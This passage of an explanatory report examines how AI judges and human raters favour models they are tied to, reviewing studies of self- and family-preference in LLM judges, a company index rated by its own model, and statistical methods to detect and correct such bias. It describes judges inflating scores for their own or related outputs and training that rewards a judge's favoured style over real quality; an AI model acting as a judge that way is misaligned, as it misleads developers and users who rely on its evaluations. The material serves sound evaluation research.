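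The researchers then paired one of a judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had scored about equally when neither was labelled. They labelled each selection as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections averaged about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with no label, the "own" label raised scores and the "another language model" label lowered them.

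Real names can have different effects, because a name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three commercial models judged blog posts under true and false names. Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, real names slightly reduced the advantage that judges gave their own answers. The reputation of a better-known rival could have offset a judge's preference for its own name.

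Hiding the author removes these effects but not a preference for familiar text. The experiment didn't test a label such as "a model from your own developer", so it is unclear whether judges would favour a related model in the same way.

### Claude's ratings of Claude's work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

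The studies of family preference can't show how much it affects the index, because they measured how highly judges rate answers, while the index classifies who led a piece of work. A judge that overrates Claude's contribution would raise the index, but one that marks Claude down, as the Qwen judge did with its relative's story feedback, would lower it.

If the index was under 1% in February, the judge can't have wrongly credited Claude with leading more than 1% of the work then. The error could have grown by August, though, even with the same judge and instructions. As Claude does more of the work, more projects fall near the line between helping and leading, where a small bias can decide the classification. Suppose Claude actually led 20% of the work in August and came close to leading another 30%. A judge that wrongly counted a fifth of those close cases as led by Claude would report 26%.

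Anthropic has a practical reason to use Claude as a judge, since a rival company's model would have to read confidential research records. Anthropic could avoid sharing these records with a rival by running a model with public weights on its own computers, or by having outside evaluators who already see such records rate a sample. Either method could reveal a bias that Claude models share.

### Training on a related judge's scores

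Developers also use AI judges to train models, which then learn the styles those judges score highly. A related judge that later evaluates such a model is likely to favour it for those styles.

Li and colleagues tested a short version of this loop. They trained a student on text written by people. GPT-4o or Gemini then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained the student on those choices. When the same two models judged these students, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students trained on the generators' answers. Training on a model's choices therefore seems to pass on less of its preferences than training on its writing.

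Even 5.2% is uncertain. Students that received no extra training, but saw four of a generator's answers as examples before each question, scored −2.7%, so scores can evidently stray a few points from zero by chance. The experiment also covered only one round of training with one small model, while a developer may train and evaluate many versions in turn.

Suppose a judge picks its favoured style 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If a model were trained to the optimum on this judge's preferences, with the same penalty as in the earlier example of training on human preferences (β = 0.1), that style's share would rise from 50% to about 88% of answers. The judge would then prefer the trained model to the untrained one in about 52% of comparisons, compared with 50% for a judge without the style preference, even though the answers were no better.

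The judge can also reward a change for the worse. It would rate a plain answer and one in its favoured style equally even if impartial raters chose the styled answer only 45% of the time. Training would therefore favour the style whenever impartial raters chose it more often than that. If they chose it between 45% and 50% of the time, the developer's own evaluation would show progress while users got slightly worse answers.

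Scores can overstate progress even when the judge isn't related to the model. Stahl and colleagues trained their feedback models using small reward models that had learned from human ratings. The reward models' scores for Gemma's feedback rose by 10% to 14% of the scale, depending on the collection of stories. When five people rated a sample on the same three qualities, their ratings rose by less than 3% of their scale. Training had fitted Gemma's feedback to the reward models more than to people's judgments. If the judge were related to the model, a shared bias towards certain styles could widen that gap, and a second judge from the same family might not reveal it.

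## Detecting bias from ties in a set of ratings

An evaluator who suspects that a tie is inflating a model's ratings needs at least two models and one rater without the tie. Suppose a related judge, human or AI, scores its relative 8.0 and another model 7.0, while an unrelated judge scores the same two models 7.2 and 6.8:

| Judge | Relative | Other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
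| Unrelated | 7.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |

The raw gap of 1.0 could mean that the relative is simply better, and the unrelated judge does prefer it by 0.4. The estimated relatedness effect is the difference between the two gaps:

(8.0 − 7.0) − (7.2 − 6.8) = 0.6.

This works because a rating is the sum of quality, leniency, any relatedness effect and random error. Subtracting one of a judge's scores from the other cancels the judge's leniency, which is in both. Subtracting one judge's gap from the other's then cancels the true difference in quality. Neither judge has a tie to the second model, so the extra 0.2 that the related judge gives it is leniency. The related judge gives its relative 0.8 more than the unrelated judge does, of which 0.2 is leniency and 0.6 is the relatedness effect.

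Random error doesn't cancel, so if each of the four scores is an average with a standard error (its typical random error) of 0.1, the estimate has a standard error of √(4 × 0.1²), or 0.2. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0.

Differences in the judges' tastes, or in how they use the scale, can look like bias. If the related judge prefers long answers and its relative writes them, the estimate will include that preference even if the tie didn't cause it. If one judge spreads its scores 2.5 times as widely as the other, it will turn a gap of 0.4 into 1.0 without favouring anyone.

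The "unrelated" judge may also have a tie. If the tie is to the other model and raises that model's score by 0.3, the unrelated judge's gap would have been 0.7 without it, and the related judge's true bias is only 0.3. If the tie is to the relative and raises its score by 0.3, the unrelated judge's gap would have been 0.1 without it, and the related judge's true bias is 0.9.

When raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, the estimated effect is the share of related raters who choose the relative's answer minus the share of unrelated raters who do.

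### Many judges and many models

More judges and models make it less likely that one judge's taste decides the result. In a fully crossed design, every judge rates every model on the same prompts, as in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues with four model families. They describe the average support that a judge gives a family as

overall average + judge's effect + family's strength + judge–family interaction.

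The interaction is the extra support that a particular judge gives a particular family, so a relatedness effect would appear there. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others still includes the family's strength. In this experiment, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers. The average family effect of 6.7 percentage points therefore came from comparing different judges on the same answers.

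Even this figure slightly overstates how much a typical judge favours its relative. Each win for one family is a loss for another, so a judge that shifts 5 points towards its relative in every match-up also lowers the other three families' averages by 1.7 points each. If all four judges do this, each family's average is 6.7 points higher from its related judge than from the others.

A regression extends the calculation to any number of judges and models, even if some ratings are missing:

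score = judge's leniency + answer's quality + effect × tie + random error.

The tie variable is 1 if the judge and the model are related and 0 otherwise. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. Because several judges score each answer, the evaluator can estimate its quality from their scores and doesn't need gold labels.

Chae and colleagues ran this kind of regression on scores for story ingredients that ten models had selected. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, the largest gap of any judge. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so much of the gap probably reflected quality. A small Qwen model scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than other models', and most judges also gave weak selections low scores.

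The regression's estimate of a tie's effect can still include the effects of anything else that related pairs have in common. Evaluators can adjust for features they have measured by adding terms to the regression. When Awuni and colleagues added answer quality, length, similarity of style and type of prompt, the family effect became slightly larger. But adding too many terms can hide a real bias. If a judge favours its relative because the relative's wording is familiar, adjusting for familiarity removes part of the effect the evaluator wanted to measure.

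The regression also needs a realistic estimate of its uncertainty. Judges tend to make mistakes on the same prompts, so ten verdicts on one prompt contain less information than ten verdicts on ten prompts. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten AI judges compare pairs of answers and drew many samples of 100 pairs. For one category of prompts, a test that treated all 1,000 votes in a sample as independent found a significant preference in 79% of samples, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. On maths prompts, the two tests almost never disagreed.

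The usual remedy is to cluster the uncertainty by prompt. The evaluator draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, keeps all ratings of each prompt together, and recalculates the effect. After this is repeated a few thousand times, the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of prompts. Awuni and colleagues obtained their range of 5.3 to 8.4 points this way.

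The result depends on the choice of judges, and clustering by prompt doesn't show how much. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the family effect in Awuni's experiment from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while removing any one of the other three raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1. Four judges are too few to predict precisely how adding a fifth would change the effect.

### Comparing one judge with an outside panel

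If every judge ranks the same answers, an evaluator can check one judge against all the others. Ansari and colleagues did this for answers to doctors' questions with a measure they call Answer Rank Bias:

average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own judge.

If a judge ranks its own answer second and the seven other judges rank that answer 4.3 on average, the bias is 2.3 places. The answer's quality doesn't affect this difference because all the judges rank the same answer, and leniency doesn't affect it because even a lenient judge can rank only one answer first.

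Answers shown in certain positions may get better ranks, so the researchers first estimated and subtracted each position's effect on the ranks. They also averaged the eight judges' results within each question before calculating the uncertainty, because the results aren't independent when a judge that moves its own answer up must move others down.

The panel can be wrong. A judge that notices a dangerous drug interaction in seven answers, but not in its own, will seem biased if the panel misses the interaction. The measure can also understate bias in the best models. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its bias score could be at most about 1.0 places. It scored 0.97 because it ranked its own answers first almost every time. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers lower, so its score could be higher, which makes its bias of 2.94 places hard to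 compare with Claude's.

An evaluator can make a similar comparison with scores by taking the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracting the panel's average score for that answer. Ansari and colleagues call this difference Answer Score Bias. Unlike the rank-based measure, it includes leniency, so a generous judge appears biased unless the evaluator also subtracts how much higher than the panel the judge scores other models' answers. Measuring the share of rivals that a judge ranks below its own answer requires no panel, but it doesn't separate bias from the quality of the judge's answer.

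An evaluator measuring family preference has to leave out the judge's own answers. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of those two answers was the judge's own, so the figure doesn't separate family preference from self-preference.

### Comparing with gold labels

Gold labels replace the panel's opinion with a trusted reference. For choices between two answers, Chen and colleagues' *Beyond the Surface* measures bias as the judge's share of wins for its own answers minus their share under the gold labels. Their mathematics implies that this difference depends on how evenly matched the answers are. Suppose a judge's bias multiplies the odds of choosing its own answer by 1.65. If its answers deserve to win half the time, the bias raises their share of wins from 50% to 62%. If they deserve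 to win 95% of the time, it raises the share only to about 97%. In percentage points, the bias looks much smaller in the second case, although the multiplier is the same.

The gold labels may be wrong too. Chen and colleagues used a panel of three AI models as their reference. The panel gave the larger Llama model 66% of the wins against the smaller one, while human raters gave it 63%. A three-point difference could easily arise by chance in a sample of 100, but it is larger than some of the biases the researchers measured with the panel.

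Spiliopoulou and colleagues model scores with a regression that represents an answer's quality as the gold score multiplied by the judge's sensitivity. The regression also has terms for self-preference, family preference, and each aspect being scored, since judges may be stricter than humans about conciseness, for example, but not about completeness.

Random error in the gold scores can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose the judge's answers are truly one point better than its rivals', but 40% of the variation in gold scores within each group of answers is random error. The regression then adjusts for only about 0.6 points of that advantage, and the remaining 0.4 appears as self-preference. If the judge's answers are worse than its rivals', the same error can hide a real bias.

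Spiliopoulou and colleagues also warn that the method relies on humans and AI judges having the same preferences apart from the bias being measured. If only the judge gives higher scores to long answers, and it also writes long answers, its preference for length will show up in the regression as self-preference. When they added the length of each answer to the regression, the estimates barely changed. They also got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges of another family.

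A judge that guesses on hard questions can also look biased. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by swapping in another model's worse answer, and this control can change which judge looks most biased. On programming questions, Qwen2.5-72B was among the least biased of 11 judges before the control and the most biased after it.

### Hiding and swapping names

An evaluator who controls what raters see can measure the effect of a name directly. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one whose expected score stays the same when only an irrelevant surface feature of the answer changes. Its examples include putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer. The name effect is

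average score under one name − average score of the same answers under another.

The test requires a set of answers and a random choice of which name each rater sees. The answers are the same under each name, so the evaluator doesn't need a second judge to control for quality. For human raters, the evaluator would show each version to different people, or wait long enough for the raters to forget the first version before showing them the second.

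Changing the name on an answer also changes the reputation attached to it. In one comparison from *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the preference for Claude's texts fell from 60% when they were labeled as Claude's to about 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. A judge related to Claude would produce this result if it favored Claude's name, but so would any judge biased against Gemini's.

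An analyst can separate the two explanations by subtracting the name's effect on untied raters from its effect on tied raters. This is the two-by-two comparison with names in place of models.

Chae and colleagues avoided reputation by using labels that named no model. Showing the "own" and "another model" labels on selections from both sources gave four conditions, to which they fitted

score = baseline + label effect + source effect + interaction + random error.

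The source effect measures whether judges preferred their own selections regardless of the label, and the interaction measures whether a label mattered more when it was true. The label changed the scores, but neither the source effect nor the interaction differed significantly from zero. The researchers had matched the selections on the judges' earlier unlabelled scores, so a large source effect would have meant the matching had failed.

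A name test can't detect favouritism based on style, because the style stays the same when the name changes. Raters who recognise a model's style may also disbelieve a false name, and the test would then understate the effect of the name.

### Applying the methods to human raters

An AI judge's developer is usually public knowledge, but the evaluator has to ask human raters about their ties before the work starts and store the answers with each rating. A useful record covers current and former employers, shares, job applications, grants and close relationships at any developer in the comparison, with dates. It lists each tie separately instead of using a single "conflict" box, because a rater with shares in one developer and a friend at another may favour both. The dates let the evaluator compare a rater's scores before and after a tie begins, which controls for the rater's stable preferences.

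The evaluator should assign items to raters at random so that employees and outsiders judge a similar mix. Otherwise, employees might choose the programming questions, where their employer's model wins 60% of comparisons, while outsiders take the medical ones, where it wins 40%. The employees would then report a win rate 20 points higher even if every rater were fair.

Tied and untied raters can then be compared in the same way as AI judges, using each rater's leniency in place of each judge's. But randomly assigning items to raters doesn't randomize which raters have ties, so the result combines the effect of the tie with any differences between raters who chose to have one and raters who didn't.

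Hidden repeats, in which a rater unknowingly sees the same item twice, measure random error. Careless raters can make careful ones look biased. Suppose the home model should win 65% of comparisons. Employees judge every pair carefully and choose it 65% of the time, while outsiders guess on a third of the pairs and choose it 60% of the time. The five-point gap comes from the outsiders' guessing, not the employees' loyalty. If guesses are the only source of inconsistency, the outsiders will reverse about one in six of their repeated verdicts, while the employees will reverse almost none.

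Reversing the order of the two answers in the repeat also shows whether raters are choosing by position. Awuni and colleagues show that a rater with a stable preference who sometimes makes random mistakes should pick different winners in the two orders at most half the time. Their Gemma judge picked different winners for 78.8% of pairs, which is consistent with picking the first answer about 88% of the time. A position bias this strong can hide a relatedness effect.

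Planted items are answers whose quality the evaluator already knows. Spiliopoulou and colleagues altered existing answers so that they deserved a low score on one particular quality, and mixed them in with the rest. They removed raters who repeatedly missed these faults and had others redo their work. Planting equally visible faults in both models' answers can also reveal favouritism. The measure is

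share of faults missed in the home model's answers − share missed in its rival's.

Suppose raters with ties to one model's developer miss 30% of the faults planted in that model's answers and 18% of those planted in a rival's, while raters without ties miss 24% and 20%. The gap is 12 points for tied raters and 4 for untied raters, so the tie appears to account for 8 points. Subtracting the untied raters' gap adjusts for the possibility that some faults are easier to overlook in one model's style. Raters who notice which items are planted may check them more carefully than the rest, which would hide the bias.

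### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose untied raters choose the home model in 50% of comparisons and the evaluator wants to detect whether tied raters choose it in 53%. The number of comparisons needed in each group is approximately

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 4,360.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The two groups together need about 8,700 comparisons. Halving the shift quadruples the number:

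| Shift to detect, in points | Comparisons per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39,200 |
| 3 | 4,360 |
| 8 | 610 |
| 15 | 170 |
| 30 | 44 |

An evaluator needs fewer comparisons when the expected share is known in advance. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons would give them a 90% chance of detecting a win rate of 65% instead of 50%. Detecting a three-point shift, which is a fifth as large, would take about 25 times as many, or 2,850. But 50% is the right benchmark only if the two models are equally good, and the evaluator usually doesn't know whether they are.

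The evaluator also needs fewer comparisons if both groups rate the same pairs of answers, because the groups will agree about many pairs for reasons unrelated to ties. If the correlation between a tied and an untied rater's verdicts on the same pair is 0.4, the number of comparisons needed falls by 40%, to about 2,600 per group.

Thousands of comparisons from a handful of people aren't enough to detect a small bias. Suppose individual raters' preference for the home model varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, whether or not they have ties. With ten raters in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many comparisons each person makes. With 100 raters in each group, about 78 comparisons per person would be enough to detect a three-point shift. The same problem affects AI judges, and it's harder to solve because a developer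 may have only a few related models to test.

Recording ties can save far more work than any of these refinements. In the earlier example, one rater in ten had a tie and chose the home model 80% of the time, which raised its overall win rate from 50% to 53%. Without a record of ties, the evaluator would have to compare the whole group with a second group known to be untied, which takes 8,700 comparisons. A record lets the evaluator compare tied and untied raters within the original group instead, where the gap is 30 points. About 220 comparisons would then be enough, including 22 by tied raters, provided those 22 came from several people.

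### Biases that leave no trace

Comparing raters shows only the difference between their biases. If both judges in the two-by-two example gave the relative an extra half point, both gaps would grow by 0.5, and the estimated effect would still be 0.6. If the unrelated judge shared all of the related judge's bias, the estimate would be zero.

AI judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of 1,000 items, or 51 of them. If their errors were independent, this would be expected to happen on fewer than one. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly

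number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to about 2.2.

Choosing judges from different developers doesn't necessarily make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. The correlation covers errors of every kind, so it doesn't show that the judges favour the same developer, but it does make agreement among judges from rival companies weaker evidence of fairness than it seems.

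A low average correlation doesn't prove that judges are independent either. Hossain and colleagues found that when only a few judges share a fault, the average correlation can fall while the majority's verdicts become less reliable. They recommend checking a panel against a small set of examples with trusted answers, since without them nobody can tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

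Unrecorded ties make the measured effect too small. If a tie raises ratings by 6 points and a quarter of the raters recorded as untied also have it, the comparison group's average rises by 1.5 points and the measured effect is only 4.5. Raters who hide a tie may also be the ones it influences most, which would shrink the measured effect further.

Name tests and planted faults can reveal some biases that all raters share, because they don't require raters with no ties to the developer. Swapping names shows whether all raters favour a famous developer, and planted faults show whether they all overlook the same errors. Neither method reveals a shared taste for a style that doesn't improve answers. If the raters and the people who write the gold labels learned that taste from one developer's guidelines, that developer's models will score too high with every rater and on the gold labels.

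## Correcting biased ratings

An evaluator can counter a conflict of interest before anyone rates the answers, when choosing the judges, or after the ratings are in. The early remedies usually take less work because they don't require estimating the size of the bias.

### Hiding who wrote an answer

Blinding takes little effort and removes any effect of a model's name, but judges still see the style of its answers. *K-Bench* (2026), which ranks nine models on scientists' real requests to AI agents, hid the models' names from its three judges. One judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second, while the other two ranked it fourth. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sol favoured a model from the same company or disagreed about quality, and they call Luna's overall rank the least trustworthy number in their results.

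Hiding model names may increase self-preference in some judges. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that large models favoured their own answers more when names were hidden than when they were shown, while small models did the opposite. Hiding them is still the better default, because showing names would let each model's reputation influence the scores.

An evaluator can also hide style by having another model rewrite every answer, which requires an extra model call for each one. In two of the experiments described earlier, about 40% to 50% of the bias remained after rewriting.

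Rewriting can also change what the evaluator wants to measure. The rewriting model may correct a mistake or introduce one, and it erases differences in tone and layout that users care about. It may also change answers from its own model family the least, which would leave them the easiest to recognise. Rewriting is therefore better suited to evaluations of accuracy than of readability, and someone should check a sample of the rewritten answers for changes in meaning.

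### Leaving out related judges

Leaving a related judge out of a model's average removes the relatedness effect, whatever its size, but it also removes that judge's leniency. Suppose two severe judges score every model 6.0 and a lenient one scores every model 7.5. A model rated by all three averages 6.5, but a model related to the lenient judge averages 6.0 because that judge's score is left out. The evaluator has to subtract each judge's leniency first, or leave the related judge out for every model.

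*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how well models support people in a crisis, shows how to check whether excluding judges from a model's own developer matters. Eleven of its 25 models shared a developer with one of the three judges. The researchers used 161,550 stored verdicts to recalculate every score without the judge from the model's own developer, then compared each model's change with the change expected from differences in the judges' leniency alone. No model had gained materially from a related judge. One of Meta's models, Muse Spark 1.3, came out 0.022 above expectation, compared with a typical unexplained variation of 0.016. If the researchers had used a single adjustment for all judges, differences in leniency would have looked like favoritism toward models from the same developer.

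Exclusion works only if the evaluator knows which judges are related. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a five-judge panel that accounts for two ways a judge can be related to the AI dental hygiene coaches it rates. Two judges, from the Qwen and Granite families, are related to the small models that the researchers trained as coaches. A third, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is related to the source of the training data. The other two are related to neither and serve as controls. An evaluator who checked only the coaches' base models would have excluded Qwen and Granite but kept Claude.

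### Panels from several developers

If every capable judge is related to a model being compared, the evaluator can reduce the effect of each judge's bias by averaging scores from a panel. A bonus of 0.6 points from one judge adds only 0.12 to the average of five. *K-Bench* recommends excluding the competing models from the panel or adding enough neutral judges that the competitors can't form a majority.

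However, even one related judge can change many results. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues with four model families, a panel with a judge related to only one of the two competing models reached a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of those changes probably reflect ordinary differences between judges.

Dilution works if the other judges don't share the tie, but a panel can't correct mistakes that its members have in common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* compared a panel of nine judges with its best member on three tests of reasoning about short texts, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer:

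| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, a panel of nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been about 94% accurate. The actual judges were right only 90.9% of the time even when all nine agreed. Better ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers. The first five judges supplied 90% of the panel's independent information, so the other four added cost but little information. Still, an evaluator may not know in advance which judge is best, and earlier research found that diverse panels did better than the average single judge.

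Weighting judges by how well they match human ratings can improve a panel. Koyama and colleagues used more than 26,000 human judgments to set the weights in Pomms, an ensemble that rates image captions. In the study's adjusted units, GPT-4o alone had a self-preference score of 1.08, while a five-model version of Pomms scored 0.15. This version agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one benchmark (56.4 against 56.1) but less on another (59.0 against 61.5).

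The biases for individual models were also larger than the low overall score suggests, and they went in both directions. The five-model Pomms overrated DeepSeek-VL2's captions by 0.67 and underrated LLaVA-OneVision's by 0.90, although both models were members of the ensemble. A three-model version had a self-preference score of 0.45, but it agreed with people more than GPT-4o did on both benchmarks. It also costs less to run than the five-model version, since every rating requires an answer from each member.

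Weights can also turn a panel back into something close to a single judge. For their child-safety test, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 70%, GPT-5.4 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5%, because these weights best matched human labels. Agreement with parents' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.55, versus 0.50 with equal weights. A response fails if its weighted score reaches 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the other two judges each give it a 1, Claude can fail it with a 2, GPT-5.4 needs a 4, and Gemini can't fail it even with a 5.

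Two Claude models had the lowest failure rates of the seven models tested. The researchers found no strong pattern of self-preference, and the human labels support the weights. But if Claude did favour Claude models by 0.6 points, the panel would reduce the bias only to 0.42 points.

### Rubrics and reference answers

More specific questions leave a judge less room to favour a familiar style. Yang and colleagues replaced the overall verdict with five separate choices, in which the judge picks the better answer for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins most of these choices wins the comparison.

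In four judges that had strongly favoured themselves, this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 percentage points to about 9. Bias in the other three must have fallen by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the paper calculated its mean. The judges were still about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking them to explain their reasoning before an overall verdict didn't reliably help and sometimes slightly increased the bias.

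The method requires only a new prompt, although the longer evaluation costs more to run. Yang and colleagues didn't test it on judges that mark themselves down, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they didn't separate self-preference from family preference. In Pombal and colleagues' study, yes-or-no criteria also reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

Giving the judge a reference answer can reduce or increase its self-preference. When Koyama and colleagues added human-written captions for comparison, GPT-4o's self-preference score fell from 1.08 to 0.55 and DeepSeek-VL2's from 2.00 to 1.33, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 1.84 to 2.64 and Molmo's from 0.86 to 2.62. An evaluator therefore needs to test reference answers on each judge before relying on them. Writing good references also takes people's time, and a reference written by someone with a conflict of interest could bring that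 person's preferences into every score.

### Subtracting the estimated bias

Subtracting a bad estimate of a judge's bias can distort ratings more than leaving the bias in. In Awuni's experiment, the Qwen judge gave its own family 62.0% of the wins, 16.0 points more than it gave the other families. Subtracting this difference would leave Qwen with 46.0%. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.4 points less than the others, so the same correction would raise Yi from 49.7% to 50.1%. Qwen, the strongest family, would then rank below Yi, the weakest.

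The better estimate compares different judges on the same answers. It gives a family effect of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Subtracting this leaves Qwen with 54.4% and Yi with 42.1%, the same average shares that the unrelated judges gave. Subtraction is therefore unnecessary if unrelated judges have already rated all the answers, because the evaluator could use their ratings instead. It can save money if the unrelated judges rate only a sample and the related judge rates the rest.

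The bias estimate may not apply to other tasks. In the study by Stahl and colleagues, the Qwen judge underrated a related model by 2.8 points on feedback about short stories. Subtracting the estimated 7.6 points would have increased the error to 10.4 points.

Subtracting percentage points also works badly when one model is much stronger, because the same bias then adds fewer points. In the earlier example of a bias that multiplies the odds by 1.65, subtracting 12 points would be right for evenly matched answers but would give 85% when the fair win rate is 95%. Dividing the odds by 1.65 works in both cases.

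### Recalibrating or retraining the judge

Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to correct AI judges' ratings. Ten models answered 500 questions and judged one another's answers, producing 450,000 verdicts. For each verdict, the network measures how closely the two answers resemble the judge's own answer to the question, then adjusts how much the verdict changes the models' Elo scores. The researchers trained it without human labels to bring each judge's scores closer to the average of all ten.

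On 100 new questions, the spread between the judges' scores fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human scores rose from 0.65 to 0.81. However, averaging the ten judges' uncorrected scores gave a correlation of 0.89. Averaging is therefore the better choice for a team that can run ten judges, while the network could help a team that can run only one after training.

Greater agreement among the judges doesn't prove that the correction worked. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed even more closely, but their scores' correlation with human scores fell to 0.51, lower than without any correction. They also warn that if most judges share a bias, the method may reinforce it.

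The human scores may also involve a conflict of interest, because they came from the annotation team at ZhipuAI, which developed three of the ten models. Five of the paper's seven authors list the company as an affiliation. This doesn't show that the scores favour its models, but labels from people with no link to any of the developers would be a better test.

A more drastic option is to retrain the judge model. Panickssery and colleagues showed that further training can change a judge's self-preference, though in their experiment the training increased it. An evaluator could instead train a judge on verdicts from people with no conflict of interest, but would then have to test it on new tasks, and again after each update. Yang and colleagues also recommend checking judges periodically, because their behaviour can change between versions.

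### Correcting with a few human labels

If every available judge has a conflict of interest, an evaluator can estimate a judge's error from a small sample of human verdicts. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this called prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine predictions with a few trusted labels.

Suppose an AI judge compares two models on 10,000 pairs of answers and gives the home model 58% of the wins. The evaluator picks 500 of the pairs at random and asks people without ties to judge them. On these 500 pairs, the AI judge gives the home model 57% and the people give it 52%. The judge therefore overrates the home model by about 5 points, and the corrected win rate is

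58% − (57% − 52%) = 53%.

The correction has its own random error. For each of the 500 pairs, the judge's verdict minus the human verdict is 1, 0 or −1. If they disagree on a quarter of the pairs, these differences have a variance of 0.25 − 0.05², or 0.2475. Adding the random error from the 10,000 pairs gives a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.2475 / 500 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 10,000) ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 points. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48.5% to 57.5%, so the evaluator can no longer distinguish the home model's lead from a tie. The original 58% had a margin of only 1 point, but that margin ignored the bias.

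The 500 human verdicts alone would have given 52% with a margin of 4.4 points, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts didn't help. A later version of the method gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with people. In this example, the best weight is about 0.48, and the estimate becomes

52% + 0.48 × (58% − 57%) ≈ 52.5%,

with a margin of 3.8 points. Human verdicts alone would need about 650 pairs for the same precision. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites a proof that if the judge is no more capable than the model it rates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

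Yang and colleagues estimated the cost of human scores by assuming three people per answer, two to three minutes each and $25 an hour. At that rate, labelling 500 pairs would cost about $1,250 to $1,900, and more if the work required experts. With the basic method, reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,200 pairs. A leaderboard of ten models has 45 possible match-ups. The judge's bias may differ in each, so each may need its own labels, and 500 per match-up would total 22,500.

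The method assumes that the 500 pairs are a random sample of the 10,000. If people label only the easy pairs, where the judge makes few mistakes, the correction will be too small. The judge's version and instructions must also be the same for both sets. The margin above treats the pairs as independent, so an evaluator with several pairs per prompt should cluster them by prompt.

The method treats the human verdicts as correct, so any bias in them carries over to the corrected rate. It also corrects only the average, so it doesn't show which of the judge's 10,000 verdicts were wrong.

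### Repairing preference data

A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so correcting the average win rate doesn't repair its training data. The developer has to change the comparisons or how the reward model learns from them. The following options all require a record of which raters had conflicts of interest.

The simplest option is to drop comparisons by raters with ties to a model's developer. In the earlier example, where one rater in ten had such a tie and chose the developer's model 80% of the time, dropping those raters lowers the model's win rate from 53% to the fair 50% and widens the margin of error by only about 5%. Dropping them loses more information if they are the only experts in a subject.

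The developer can keep more data by dropping only the employee's comparisons that include the home model. If six developers each have one model and every pair is compared equally often, the home model appears in 5 of the 15 pairs, so the developer can keep two-thirds of the employee's comparisons. This assumes that the employee has no reason to favour one rival over another.

Down-weighting keeps all the comparisons but gives less weight to the choices of raters with conflicts of interest. Halving the weight of those choices lowers the home model's win rate from 53% to 51.6%, so about half of the bias remains. This may be a reasonable compromise when data are scarce and the bias is small compared with random error.

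The reward model can also learn the effect of the tie separately:

log-odds of choosing the home model = difference in answer scores + tie effect.

The tie effect applies only to tied raters. In the example, it would be ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, and the difference in answer scores would be zero. After training, the developer discards the tie effect and keeps the answer scores. This method uses all the data, but if tied raters judged different kinds of questions or knew the subject better, the tie effect may reflect those differences rather than bias.

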